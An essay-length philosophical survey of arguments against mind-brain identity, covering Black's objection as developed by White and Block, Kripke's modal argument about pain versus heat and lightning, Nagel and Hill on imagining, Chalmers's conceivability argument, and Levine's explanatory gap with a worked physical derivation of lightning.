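The philosopher D. M. Armstrong regarded bodily sensations as perceptions of states of our own bodies. On this view, someone with a sore foot is perceiving something wrong with the foot, and we might call the hurtfulness a property of the foot. But a local anaesthetic stops a foot from hurting without repairing it. The hurtfulness therefore belongs to the patient's experience, and the identity theorist still has to account for it. Smart preferred to discuss after-images, the kind of sensation for which his account works best.

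### White, Block and the extra property

Black's objection is now usually called the property dualism argument. In *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, Block ranks it among the major arguments for dualism, credits Stephen White with doing the most to sharpen it, and tries to refute it. Block and White disagree about whether someone who picks out one thing in two ways must be using two of its properties.

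White thinks so because we have to make sense of a rational person who doesn't know the identity is true. Suppose a woman believes there is life on the evening star but not on the morning star. She is mistaken but isn't contradicting herself. We can describe the world as she takes it to be, with an inhabited body visible after sunset and an uninhabited one visible before sunrise. To do so, we need two properties, which she wrongly assigns to two bodies.

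Suppose that she doubts whether her pain is brain process B. To describe what she believes, we need a property by which she thinks of the pain as well as one by which she thinks of the brain process. If we used the neural property for both, we would be attributing a contradiction to her. In *Property dualism, phenomenal concepts, and the semantic premise*, White defends the principle behind this reasoning, which Brian Loar had named the semantic premise and rejected. The principle is that if two concepts with no a priori connection pick out the same thing, at least one of them does so through some further property of that thing.

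Block replies that "a way of picking something out" can mean either something about the thinker, such as the concept she uses, or a property of the thing she is thinking about. Two different concepts can pick something out by the same property. A cook who asks for the jug of water and a chemist who asks for the jug of H2O both pick out the jug by what is in it, and the contents are the same whether or not the cook knows any chemistry. Similarly, someone may pick out her state by its painfulness, and painfulness may be a neural property, although she can't tell this just from being in pain.

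Block calls a property "thick" if it can have a hidden nature like this, and "thin" if it can't. The argument for property dualism works only if painfulness is thin, and a materialist has no reason to grant this. In *The Property Dualism Argument Against Physicalism*, Botterell also argues that White's version fails, and he too distinguishes two ways of understanding its central notion.

A dualist might accept that painfulness has a hidden neural nature and ask how someone in pain recognizes it without knowing that nature. A cook who knows no chemistry can recognize water because it is clear and drinkable and comes out of the tap. If someone in pain also recognizes painfulness by some other property, that property must be physical or non-physical, and Black's objection applies again.

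Block's supporters can answer that a person in pain is aware of the property directly, not by way of another property. Some awareness must be direct, because if we were aware of every property by way of another, the series would never end. Dualists agree, since they think she is directly aware of her pain's hurtfulness. But they also think that this direct awareness lets her know what kind of property it is, whereas materialists think she can be directly aware of a neural property without knowing that it is neural.

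## Kripke's argument that pain is not like heat or lightning

Place and Smart thought that lightning is an electrical discharge but might not have been, and they wanted to say the same about pain and some brain process. In lectures at Princeton in 1970, the American logician Saul Kripke argued that they were wrong about lightning, because if it is an electrical discharge, it could not have been anything else. In the last few pages of the published lectures, *Naming and Necessity* (Kripke 1980), he used this account against the identity theory, arguing that it works for heat and lightning but not for pain.

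### Why no identity is contingent

The starting point is a short proof, which Kripke (1971), in *Identity and Necessity*, wrote out in symbols. In words it goes like this:

1. Every object x is necessarily identical with x.
2. If x is identical with y, then whatever is true of x is true of y (Leibniz's law).
3. So if x is identical with y, then y, like x, is necessarily identical with x.

The conclusion is that if x = y, then □(x = y), where □ means "necessarily", or "in every possible situation in which the thing exists". Kripke might never have been born, but he could not have existed and been somebody else.

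Maunu traces the argument that identities are necessary to a 1947 paper by the logician Ruth Barcan. Maunu thinks the usual formulation is faulty, but that a better one reaches the same conclusion without Leibniz's law. Kripke thought the conclusion hardly goes beyond the argument's first line, that x is necessarily identical with x. Only x is identical with x, so "everything identical with x is necessarily identical with x" is a longer way of saying the same thing.

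Many philosophers nonetheless found it paradoxical to conclude that no identity is contingent, because they thought there were obvious counterexamples. Kripke's example is that the first Postmaster General of the United States was the inventor of bifocals. Both descriptions fit Benjamin Franklin, who might never have invented bifocals. But the contingent fact is that one man was both. If somebody else had invented bifocals, Franklin would still have been identical to himself.

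### Rigid designators and the metre stick

Kripke introduced the term "rigid designator" to explain how some identity statements can be contingent even though every identity is necessary. A rigid designator picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "The President of the United States in 1970" is not rigid, because it picks out Richard Nixon but would have picked out Hubert Humphrey if Humphrey had won the 1968 election. "Nixon" is rigid, because nobody but Nixon could have been Nixon. His parents could have given him another name, but we still use our name for him when we describe that situation.

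A true identity statement is therefore necessary if both its terms are rigid designators, but it can be contingent if either is not. That is why Feigl's example about Washington is contingent. Washington could not have been another city, but another city could have had that weather or been the seat of government.

People often use a description to introduce a name, but the name need not mean the same as the description. Kripke's example is the metre. Suppose someone stipulates that one metre is to be the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain moment. He then knows, without measuring anything, that the stick was one metre long at that moment. But if someone had heated the stick just beforehand, it would have been slightly longer than a metre. He used the description "the length of that stick" only to pick out the length he meant. In Kripke's terms, the description fixed the reference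 of "one metre" without giving its meaning.

If this is right, someone can know a contingent truth a priori. There are also necessary truths that people can learn only by observation. "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star. Because they are names, both refer to Venus in every possible situation, so Hesperus is necessarily Phosphorus. But ancient astronomers could not have worked out by reasoning alone that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

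When we say that something might have turned out otherwise, we sometimes mean only that we didn't know how it would turn out, so it may still be necessary. In 1970, as far as anyone knew, four colours might or might not have been enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians have since proved that four are enough, and this could never have been otherwise.

### Imitation lightning

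On Kripke's account, the flash by which people first identified lightning fixed the reference of the word "lightning", as the standard metre stick fixed the reference of "one metre". The word refers to the phenomenon that in fact causes such flashes in storms. It refers to the same phenomenon when we talk about possible situations in which nobody sees a flash, or in which something else causes one. Franklin and his successors discovered that this phenomenon is an electrical discharge, so lightning is an electrical discharge in every possible situation where it occurs.

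Kripke admits that we can imagine the same sort of flash lighting up the night sky without an electrical discharge, but he denies that we are then imagining lightning. If someone produced such a flash today with an apparatus that fooled everyone for miles around, we would say that it had looked like lightning but wasn't.

This example also explains why the identity seems contingent. People who say that lightning might have turned out not to be electrical are partly right, because someone could have had the same evidence that people had before the 1750s, a bright crooked flash followed by a bang, in a world where the cause was not electrical. But the flash in that world would only have resembled lightning.

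Kripke's argument still applies even though "electrical discharge" is a broad category, because he held that statements placing one kind within another, such as "cats are animals", are also necessary if true.

Kripke gave heat the most attention. He took it to be the motion of molecules, which is only roughly right, but his argument does not depend on the details. We pick out heat by a sensation he called S. Heat might have existed without causing S in anyone if, for instance, there had been no animals. Creatures with different nerve endings might also have felt S when light fell on them. Kripke held that light would then have given them the sensation of heat, but would not have been heat.

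Smart considered an objector who could imagine being turned to stone and still feeling pain, and replied that he could likewise imagine lightning as a purely optical phenomenon. On Kripke's account, Smart was really imagining imitation lightning, so to keep the comparison he would have to say that the objector was imagining imitation pain.

### The argument about pain

Kripke uses "C-fibre stimulation" to stand for whatever brain process the identity theorist equates with pain, and he admits that he knows almost nothing about C-fibres. Real C-fibres are outside the brain and often fire without causing pain.

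1. "Pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are rigid designators. So if pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could have occurred without the other.
2. It seems that either could have occurred without the other.
3. So an identity theorist has to explain why something impossible seems possible.
4. For heat, the explanation is that something could have felt like heat without being heat, and heat could have existed without feeling like anything to anyone.
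5. Nothing could feel like pain without being pain, and nothing could be pain without feeling like pain.
6. So the explanation that works for heat does not work for pain.
7. Unless there is some other explanation, pain and C-fibre stimulation really could have occurred separately, in which case they are not identical.

The fifth premise separates pain from lightning. A person can have all the evidence of a lightning flash when there is no lightning, but a person who has all the evidence of being in pain, including how it feels, is in pain. Kripke traces this difference to how we pick out each phenomenon. We pick out heat by one of its accidental effects, the sensation it produces in us. We pick out pain by how it feels, and nothing could be a pain without feeling that way.

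He also put the point as a story about God creating the world. To create heat, God needs only to set molecules moving. A planet with a fire burning on it is hot even if nobody is there. To make the heat *feel* hot, God must also create creatures that get sensation S when they are near the fire. This further step makes people feel the heat, though it may look like turning molecular motion into heat.

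Suppose God has created creatures whose C-fibres are firing. It seems that he still has to make them feel this as pain, and not as a tickle, warmth, or nothing. If that is a further task, then C-fibre stimulation can exist without pain, and the two are distinct. In the case of heat, we could say that the further task was to give observers the sensation of heat, not to create heat itself. We can't say the same of pain, because there is no observer apart from the person who is in pain.

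An identity theorist will answer that God had nothing more to do, because in creating the process he created the pain. The story does not refute this answer, but it shows vividly how contingent the connection between the process and the pain seems, which was the second premise, and how little the heat example helps to explain that appearance away.

Kripke applied the same reasoning to token identity. A person's toothache at six o'clock seems able to exist without the brain event identified with it, and the event seems able to occur without the toothache. Place preferred to say that an experience *consists* of brain processes, but this does not avoid the problem. In a footnote about a statue and the lump of matter that makes it up, Kripke points out that anyone who holds such a view must still accept that the statue has to exist wherever the matter is suitably arranged. Similarly, an identity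 theorist who said that pain consists of brain processes would still have to accept that the right arrangement of those processes could not occur without pain.

### What Kripke left unanswered

Kripke thought his argument told "heavily" against the usual forms of materialism, but he did not claim it was a proof. Identity theorists might find another way to explain the seeming contingency. In his last footnote he also admitted that they had given positive arguments he had not answered. He found some of these weak or ideological, but others "highly compelling", and he could not yet answer the compelling ones convincingly.

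Kripke didn't say which arguments he meant. An obvious candidate is Lewis's argument from causal roles. Someone who thinks that pains are not physical still has to say either that physiology will never fully explain why a person winces or that the pain doesn't cause the wince. Kripke's argument makes neither claim easier to believe.

Kripke also refused to conclude that Descartes was right. Elsewhere in the lectures he argued that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg. He thought that if we had a clear idea of the soul as an independent thing, it would be hard to see why a soul should need one particular sperm and egg. He called the mind–body problem "wide open and extremely confusing".

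### Is "pain" rigid?

Lewis would reject the first premise, because he thought that "pain", like "the winning number", can refer to different things in different possible situations. If human nerves had developed differently, some other state would have played the role of pain and would have been pain. "Pain is C-fibre stimulation" would then be contingent in the same way as the statement about bifocals, because "pain" is not rigid. Lewis would not need to explain away the apparent contingency, because C-fibre stimulation could have occurred without being pain.

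Pelman, in *Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'*, thinks the dispute between Kripke and Lewis is ultimately about whether "pain" is rigid. His test is the common conviction that a state is pain if and only if it feels like pain. Lewis accepted this conviction, and held in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* that a theory of what makes a state pain is automatically a theory of how that state feels. But then, on his account, how a state feels also depends on its role, so the state that is now somebody's toothache might have existed and felt like something else, or like nothing.

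Benjamin Franklin could have existed without being an inventor, but Kripke thought it "self-evidently absurd" that a particular pain could have existed without being a sensation.

Speaks (2005) adds in *Kripke on the distinctness of the mind from the body* that it doesn't matter much whether the terms in such arguments are already rigid, because Kripke could replace them with terms that are. A patient could use "this" to name the way her toothache feels, whatever role it plays, and ask whether *this* could have occurred without the brain process. Kripke could then make his argument without the word "pain". Lewis could block it only by claiming that the feeling she named might not have felt that way.

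Soames, in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, finds a gap in the first premise without relying on Lewis's theory. A general term can be rigid even if the things it applies to might not have been of the kind it stands for. For example, "blue" stands for the same colour in every possible situation, but a blue door could have been red. So even if "pain" is rigid, it doesn't follow that a particular pain could not have existed without being a pain.

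Soames imagines that surgeons had given someone extra "D-fibres" that counteract the effects of C-fibres. The C-fibre stimulation that in fact gave him a headache this morning would then have given him pleasure. If that stimulation was his headache, the headache could have existed without hurting. Kripke would conclude that the stimulation was not the headache. Soames thinks that Kripke has not given strong reasons for preferring that conclusion, especially if a pain is an inner perception of injury that plays a certain part in guiding behaviour.

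But he isn't sure that pain is nothing more than this. He imagines creatures that detect injuries by hearing pleasant music in their heads, louder for worse injuries, and that react to the music much as we react to pain. He doubts that they are in pain. He concludes that Kripke's arguments are inconclusive, not that Kripke was wrong.

A type identity theorist has a simpler response to the D-fibre example. She can say that the headache was a larger brain process that included the C-fibre stimulation, and that the D-fibres would have changed that process. She then accepts the first premise. She holds that "pain" is rigid and that the identity is necessary, so she must explain why it seems contingent.

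### Does Kripke treat "heat" and "pain" alike?

Polák (2022), in *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument*, objects that the examples of heat and pain differ only because Kripke set them up differently. For heat, Kripke distinguishes molecular motion from the feeling of heat, and we can add the brain state of the person who feels it. For pain, he has only the feeling and the brain state. By convention, "heat" stands for something physical and "pain" for something mental. If "pain" stood for damage in the body, a person could have a pain without feeling it, just as a room can be hot with nobody in it.

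Polák notes that this use of "pain" is not far-fetched. Kevin Reuter and Justin Sytsma concluded from questionnaires that ordinary people think pains are states of the body and can exist without anyone feeling them. An injured player who notices the pain in his ankle only after the match might well agree that pains can go unfelt.

But this changes the subject. The identity theorists did not claim that damage to an ankle is a brain process. They claimed that the *experience* is one. If we use "pain" for the damage, Kripke can restate his argument about the feeling of pain. The feeling of heat is in the same position, because nothing can feel exactly like the feeling of heat without being the feeling of heat. So Polák is right that the word "pain" is ambiguous, but the ambiguity doesn't rescue the comparison. (He half concedes this in a footnote, where he grants that Kripke may simply mean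 felt pain.)

Drawing on David Rosenthal, Polák makes the more radical suggestion that a state might have the quality of pain while the person isn't conscious of it. If so, people who think they are imagining a brain process without pain may be imagining it with a pain that nobody notices. This would explain away half of the seeming contingency. The suggestion contradicts Whiting's doctrine that a pain is its feel. Even if that doctrine is false, a person who notices the pain has a conscious experience, and it seems that whatever brain process makes the pain conscious could also have occurred without any experience.

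Another way to deny the fifth premise is to treat "pain" exactly like "gold". Just as fool's gold looks like gold but is a different substance, there could be "fool's pain", which hurts but isn't pain because it isn't C-fibre stimulation. This view is consistent, but someone with fool's pain would want relief just as badly as someone with real pain. We would also still have to say what the first person's state is, which is the question we were using the word "pain" to ask.

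Lastly, Polák thinks that the argument leaves out evidence, because it rests on the unreasonable assumption that exactly the same brain activity could occur whether or not somebody is in pain. He is probably right about actual brains, but a dualist who believes in strict laws connecting brain and mind would agree. Kripke's question was whether the same brain activity could have occurred without pain if those laws had not held.

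### Two ways of imagining

The identity theorist's best hope is to accept that anything that feels like pain is pain, and to find another explanation of why the identity seems contingent. Nagel outlined one in footnote 11 of "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", and Doggett and Stoljar's *Does Nagel's Footnote Eleven Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* examines it at length.

Nagel distinguished two ways of imagining something. We imagine a thing *perceptually* by putting ourselves in a state like the one we would be in if we perceived it, as when we picture a brain on a table. We imagine a thing *sympathetically* by putting ourselves in a state like the thing itself, as when we imagine a headache by calling up a feeling a little like one. We can imagine only mental states sympathetically.

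When someone tries to imagine a headache without its brain process, she imagines the headache sympathetically and the absence of the brain process perceptually. The two kinds of imagining are independent, so she can combine any headache with any brain, or with none. The connection between the headache and the brain process would therefore seem contingent to her even if it were necessary.

Hill (1997), in *Imaginability, Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, developed this into what he considered a fully satisfactory answer to the argument against type identity. He thought combining the two kinds of imagining often leads us to imagine impossible things. Doggett and Stoljar illustrate his point with the example of a reader who looks at some printed words and sympathetically imagines that the words are thinking about functionalism.

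Hill also disagreed with Kripke about heat. According to Doggett and Stoljar, he held that people normally know what they are imagining. So a person who says she is imagining heat without molecular motion really is imagining that, and isn't confusing heat with something that feels like it. He thought her mistake comes from combining an everyday idea with a theoretical one, and that people who imagine pain without C-fibre stimulation make the same mistake. If he is right, heat and pain are alike, though not for the reason Smart gave.

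Doggett and Stoljar have several objections.

- **It rules out too much.** Imagining the perfect actor, whose pain is all pretence, also combines the two kinds. If we can't trust the combination, we can't use the actor against behaviourism.
- **It rules out too little.** Some people imagine a zombie, which is what philosophers call a creature physically just like a person but with no experiences. Nobody has to imagine the zombie's experiences sympathetically, since it has none. Similarly, to imagine being blind we don't have to imagine darkness.
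- **Independence is not a fault in itself.** We can imagine seeing a lemon and imagine feeling one, and we can vary the two separately. Nobody concludes that we can't trust ourselves when we imagine both at once.
- **It gets heat wrong.** They find that once they have understood the difference between heat and what feels like heat, it no longer seems to them that there could be heat without molecular motion. If Hill were right, it should still seem so.

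Something that looks like a lemon but feels like wax is possible, and we can imagine it because sight and touch are independent. So the independence of two kinds of imagining, which Nagel describes in his footnote, doesn't show that what we imagine is impossible. But it does show that we would be able to imagine a headache without its brain process whether or not this was possible, so our ability to imagine it is weaker evidence than Kripke needs.

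Chalmers objects that we can always find some psychological explanation of why something seems possible, and that finding one settles nothing. Doggett and Stoljar answer that it depends on the explanation. For example, if we learned that a drink had caused the impression, we would have good reason to ignore the impression.

They also point out that we can defeat a piece of evidence either by showing that it is unreliable, as Nagel and Hill tried to do, or by outweighing it with better evidence on the other side. An identity theorist who can't explain away the seeming contingency may still have good reason to believe the identity, if the positive arguments are strong enough.

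Soames thinks that the apparent contingency of these identities needs no special explanation, either for heat or for pain. Nobody could rule out a priori that heat was something other than molecular motion. People conclude from this that it could have been something else, because they confuse what they can coherently conceive with what is possible. The same confusion would explain why the identity of pain with a brain process seems contingent.

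He supports this with an example in which no description fixes the reference. Suppose a person could not have existed without a body made of molecules. She would still need evidence to find out that she has such a body, and it might still seem to her that she could have existed without one. But she doesn't pick herself out by a description, so she can't be confusing herself with someone else who fits it.

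A defender of Kripke can reply that she is imagining someone who has exactly her experiences but whose body isn't made of molecules. This person would be an imitation of her in the sense that matters to Kripke, because the two would have the same evidence. But the reply works only if such a person is possible, and an identity theorist who thinks that experiences are processes in brains made of molecules will deny that.

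In *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, Nagel (1998) held that the connection between mind and body strongly appears to be contingent and that this appearance must be an illusion, but that we should not reject it by reducing consciousness to something else in the usual way.

### Chalmers's two-dimensional argument

Kripke relied on particular impressions that something is possible, and on the failure of one way of explaining those impressions away. He did not defend a general rule for inferring what is possible from what we can conceive. Chalmers supplied one in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) by separating two questions we can ask about a word and an imagined situation.

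We can imagine a world in which glowing gas, with no electric charge, causes the flashes in storms. There are two ways, or "dimensions", of reading the word "lightning" when we describe that world. On the first, we suppose that our own world turns out to be like that, and the word refers to the gas. On the second, we hold fixed that discharges cause the flashes in our own world, and the word refers to nothing in the imagined world, because the gas is only imitation lightning. So "lightning is an electrical discharge" is false of the imagined world on the first reading and necessarily true on the second.

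For "pain" the two readings give the same answer, according to Chalmers. Whether we treat an imagined world as our own or as a mere might-have-been, pain is whatever hurts there. His argument is then, in outline:

1. We can conceive, without any contradiction, a world that fits the complete physical description of ours but in which nobody feels anything.
2. If we can conceive of something without contradiction, however carefully we think about it, then there is a possible world that fits the description on the first reading.
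3. The two readings agree for words such as "pain". If they also agree for the terms of physics, there is a possible world that is physically the same as ours but has no pain in it.
4. In that case the physical facts do not guarantee that there is pain, and materialism is false.

The materialist can use the condition in the third step to resist the argument. Physics may describe what charge and mass do without revealing what they are in themselves. If so, the imagined world may fit the physical description but lack the underlying nature of our matter, and that nature may be what makes experience possible. This is close to Feigl's view that physical science describes brain processes only indirectly.

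The argument has a wider target than Kripke's. In *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem*, Balog describes such arguments as attempts to show that consciousness is neither identical with nor realized by anything physical. If the argument works, it refutes functionalism as well as the identity theory.

Most of the controversy is about the second premise. Soames would reject it, since he thinks we can coherently conceive of many impossible things. Balog (1999), in *Conceivability, Possibility, and the Mind-Body Problem*, replies that a zombie would use the word "pain" much as we do, and could reason through the same steps to the conclusion that its world contains something non-physical. By hypothesis its world contains nothing non-physical, so the zombie's conclusion would be false.

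## Whether the identity explains how pain feels

Kripke and Chalmers argued from what seems possible to what exists, and most of their critics attacked that step. In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), Levine agreed with the critics that the step fails, but thought Kripke had noticed a real difference between pain and heat. ("Qualia" means what experiences are like.) He thought the difference was in how much the identity statements about them explain.

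### The explanatory gap

Heat is the motion of molecules, and this identity explains what people ordinarily want to know about heat. Faster molecules push their neighbours further apart, so mercury climbs a thermometer and warm air expands and rises. Levine thought that once physicists have explained effects like these, the only thing left to explain about heat is how it feels to us, which is a question about experience.

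"Pain is C-fibre stimulation" would explain a good deal too, if it were true. We could trace how a pin excites nerve endings, how these excite the C-fibres, and how the C-fibres make the person pull away. But it would not explain why the process hurts. Levine called this the explanatory gap. He also gave an example from vision. Suppose scientists have a complete physical account, R, of what happens in someone looking at a ripe apple, and another, G, of what happens when she looks at a cucumber. The accounts explain how she tells the two apart, but nothing in R explains why apples look to her the way they do and not the way cucumbers do. We can just as easily imagine the process described in G coming with the look of an apple.

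Levine did not conclude that materialism is false. His later paper *On Leaving Out What It's Like* distinguishes two ways in which a theory can leave something out. It may have no terms that refer to the thing, or it may refer to the thing without explaining it. He thought physical theories of the mind leave things out only in the second way. He still had a reason to think that pains are physical, because otherwise it is hard to see how they could make anyone wince. *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* lists Frank Jackson and Chalmers among those who infer some form of dualism from the gap, and Colin McGinn and Scott Sturgeon among those who, like Levine, do not.

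Levine's later paper uses boiling water as its example of a successful explanation. Some fast-moving H2O molecules near the surface escape the pull of the others and press on the air above. This pressure rises with the molecules' average energy. When it equals atmospheric pressure, large bubbles form inside the liquid and burst at the surface. Levine held that, given a detailed enough version of this explanation, it is inconceivable that H2O should fail to boil at 212 °F at sea level, provided the rest of chemistry stays the same. The detail matters, because in the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc slowly heated water to 103 °C in a narrow-necked flask in an oil bath and saw only a few large bubbles. But Levine thought that however much detail we add to an explanation in terms of nerve cells, we can still coherently suppose that everything in it happens and the creature feels nothing.

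He also noticed that the identity of pain with a brain process seems contingent in both directions, whereas the identity of water with H2O seems contingent in only one. We can conceive of another liquid that looks and behaves like water, but not of H2O that doesn't. With pain, we seem able to conceive of the feeling without the brain process and the brain process without the feeling.

Levine took our ability to imagine pain without the brain process as evidence that an explanation is missing, and he thought we can imagine this because the explanation is missing. This is no more circular than a doctor taking a fever as evidence of the infection that causes it. But fevers can have other causes, and Nagel and Hill had suggested that we can imagine pain without the brain process because we imagine pains and brains in two independent ways. A safer way to check for a missing explanation is to try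 to derive the everyday facts from the physical ones and see where the derivation stops.

### From a hot channel of air to thunder

Physicists can describe a lightning return stroke without mentioning flashes or thunder. For tens of millionths of a second, a current that peaks at 30,000 amperes flows through a channel of air a few centimetres wide and several kilometres long, and heats it to roughly 30,000 kelvin.

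At that temperature, collisions break the air's molecules into atoms and knock electrons off the atoms. When the electrons slow down near the ions or rejoin them, they give off light, much of it at wavelengths the human retina responds to, between 400 and 700 nanometres. The light takes about 33 millionths of a second to reach an observer ten kilometres away, who therefore sees a bright, sudden flash, as crooked as the leader's path through the air.

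By the gas law PV = NkT, pressure is proportional to temperature if the gas has no time to expand. Heating the air from 300 to 30,000 kelvin would multiply its pressure by more than a hundred, because the molecules also break into more particles. The channel starts to expand while the current is still heating it, so the real pressure is lower, but it is still many times that of the surrounding air. The channel therefore pushes outwards faster than sound, producing a shock wave that weakens into an ordinary sound wave as it spreads. Sound travels 340 metres per second, so a listener one kilometre from the near end of the channel and six from the far end hears the thunder start after three seconds and continue for nearly fifteen more.

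Dry wood catches fire at around 300 °C. A single lightning stroke is often too brief to light it, but a weaker current sometimes follows and keeps the channel hot for long enough. In a living tree, the current boils the sap. The steam takes up about 1,700 times as much room as the water it came from, so the trunk bursts.

To see why lightning kills cattle, we need one more formula. If a current I enters the ground and spreads out evenly, the voltage between two points at distances r₁ and r₂ from the strike is

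V = (ρI / 2π) × (1/r₁ − 1/r₂)

where ρ measures how strongly the soil resists current. In damp soil ρ is about 100 ohm-metres. Suppose a cow faces the strike, with her front feet ten metres from it and her hind feet eleven and a half. The voltage between them is about 6,200 volts, and the current it drives passes through her chest. A man standing at the same distance with his feet half a metre apart gets about 2,300 volts. Nerves and muscles work by moving small amounts of charge, so a current from outside makes muscles contract and can stop the heart.

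Someone who has followed these steps can't coherently suppose that the current flowed under the usual laws of physics and the storm stayed dark and silent. To derive that lightning is the discharge, she also needs to know that "lightning" means roughly whatever it is in storms that flashes, thunders, burns and shocks.

The derivation contains smaller steps of the same kind, such as the one from "pressure wave" to "thunder". Seeger, in *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument*, complains that philosophers neglect these bridging steps. Levine said it was inconceivable that *H2O* would fail to boil, but the question was why *water* boils. Levine did recognize the need for such steps, writing that before chemists can explain why water is colourless, they have to say what being colourless is in terms of how a substance reflects light.

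### The same attempt for pain

Suppose a drop of hot oil lands on a cook's hand.

1. When her skin gets hotter than about 43 °C, protein channels in the endings of some nociceptors open and let charged atoms in, which sets off impulses.
2. The impulses travel up her arm much faster in A-fibres than in C-fibres. This explains why she reports a sharp pain at once and a duller one nearly a second later.
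3. In the spinal cord, some of the impulses excite the nerve cells that control her arm muscles. This explains why she jerks her hand away before she has had time to think.
4. Other impulses lead to activity in the thalamus, the insula and elsewhere, which changes what she attends to, remembers, says and does. This explains why she swears, runs cold water over her hand and is more careful with the pan next time.
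5. It hurts.

Nobody can yet fill in the fourth step properly, but we know what filling it in would be like, because a network of cells could speak and remember. The derivation fails at the fifth step. The first four steps are about charges, cells and movements, and more detail of the same kind wouldn't bring us any closer to explaining why pain hurts. Trogdon (2021), in *Transparency and the Explanatory Gap*, describes such explanations as lacking transparency, since they don't make clear why the thing explained should be true given what explains it.

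The 2026 experiments in which Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the insula illustrate Levine's question, because current at one site caused pain and current at a neighbouring site caused tingling. Further research may well find differences between the cells at these sites or in their connections. But we would still want to know why one pattern of activity feels painful and the other feels like tingling.

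We can complete the derivation by adding the premise "pain is whatever state makes people pull away, swear and take aspirin". Lewis thought this was roughly what the word means, so he would say that the derivation for pain then works as well as the one for lightning. Levine agreed that this role is part of our concept of pain, but thought the concept also includes how pain feels. The derivation for lightning also leaves out how the flash looks and how a shock feels. Levine would count these as further cases of the same gap, since they are facts about someone's experience.

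If integrated information theorists could derive the structure of some experiences, they would narrow the gap. But Levine's example of the apple and the cucumber suggests that they would not close it, because two experiences might have the same structure and still differ in what they are like.

A materialist might treat the link between brain process and feeling as a basic fact that has no explanation. Physics has some basic facts, such as the strength of gravity, which nobody has derived from anything deeper. Few people think this is a flaw in the theory of falling bodies. Levine replied that basic facts belong at the lowest level of nature. As far as we know, consciousness occurs only in highly organized systems, and it would be odd to find a basic fact there. Smart had made much the same complaint about the dualists' laws.

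He also argued that if we knew which properties of C-fibre stimulation make it hurt, we could look for them in other animals. Without that knowledge, no evidence could decide whether pain is C-fibre stimulation or is "C-fibre stimulation or the opening of D-valves", where D-valves are parts of an imaginary alien's hydraulic nervous system. So even if pain is identical to a physical state, we couldn't establish that it is. This makes the problem of octopus pain worse, because the identity theorist needs to know how similar two brain processes must be to count as the same kind of pain.

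### Do ordinary identities follow from physics?

Levine's contrast requires that facts about water and lightning follow from physics. In 1999 Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker denied this. According to Polger, in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*, the question matters because some recent arguments against physicalism depend on contrasting consciousness with cases like water. If facts about water don't follow from physics either, pain does not differ from water in this respect.

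Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, replied that ordinary facts do follow if we start with enough information, which they divided into four parts.

- P contains all the truths of a completed physics, including where every particle is and which laws it obeys.
- Q says what it is like to be each conscious creature at each moment.
- T says that there is nothing in the world beyond what P and Q require.
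- I is like the "You are here" arrow on a map. It tells the reasoner who she is and what time it is.

They argued that somebody with unlimited reasoning ability could work out from these four, without further observation, that water is H2O, where it is and when it boils. They included Q because we recognize water, heat and colour partly by how they appear to us. They left open whether Q follows from the other three, but pointed out that their argument for water doesn't show that it does. That argument moves from small-scale structure and behaviour to large-scale structure and behaviour and then adds appearances, so it can't be used to derive the appearances.

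Block and Stalnaker objected that we have no definition of "water" in physical terms that would let us deduce facts about water from physical facts. Chalmers and Jackson agreed, but argued that we don't need one. Suppose Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Anyone who understands the word "know" can see that Smith didn't know his conclusion was true, although philosophers have failed for decades to define knowledge. In the same way, they argued, a person who understands "water" could identify water from a full description of the world that never used the word.

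Block and Stalnaker also imagined a woman who has never heard that water is made of molecules. She is given a correct physical theory and a description of some boiling H2O. She can't deduce that water is boiling, since for all she knows the theory describes some other planet. Chalmers and Jackson answered that she lacks only indexical information (I), which would tell her where she is in the world the theory describes.

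Another of their cases is "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that does everything molecular motion does. If it existed, there would be two kinds of heat, so heat would not be molecular motion, though the physics would be exactly as it is now. Block and Stalnaker said that we reject ghost heat because it is an unnecessary complication, not because physics rules it out. Chalmers and Jackson accepted this, but held that we use simplicity in deciding to believe T. Once we have T, it excludes ghost heat, and the facts about heat follow by reasoning alone.

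This answer seems to succeed, but it lets Smart ask why simplicity can persuade us that there is no ghost heat but not that there are no non-physical pains. Perhaps it can do both. But even if we believed that the pain is the brain process, we still couldn't work out from the process that it hurts, which is all Levine claimed.

The rest of the dispute is harder to judge because nobody can carry out the full derivation. Block and Stalnaker suspected that when we say from the armchair what would count as water, we draw on scientific theories absorbed from our culture, so our reasoning isn't really a priori. Chalmers and Jackson replied that people can also say what would count as water in imaginary worlds where those theories are false, so the theories can't be what justifies their answers.

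The contrast with pain may hold even if Block and Stalnaker are right. Someone who has derived the light, the pressure wave, the burnt wood and the dead cattle only has to decide whether to call their cause "lightning". But someone who has derived the cook's movements and words can still wonder whether her hand hurts, and that isn't a question about what to call something.

Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, challenges the contrast. He argues that there is already a gap in getting from two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom to an H2O molecule, before we get from H2O to water, and that we need a principle about parts and wholes to cross it. The derivation of lightning likewise assumes that many moving charges make up one discharge. However, principles about parts and wholes are very general and apply to tables and clouds as much as to lightning, whereas a principle that took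 us from neurons to hurting would apply to almost nothing else.

### Why is Mark Twain Samuel Clemens?

Block and Stalnaker also replied that "Identities don't have explanations". We can ask why Samuel Clemens wrote under the name Mark Twain, or why nobody told us that he did. But there is no reason why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, because they are one man, who couldn't have failed to be himself. If pain is a brain process, it is equally misguided to ask why it is one.

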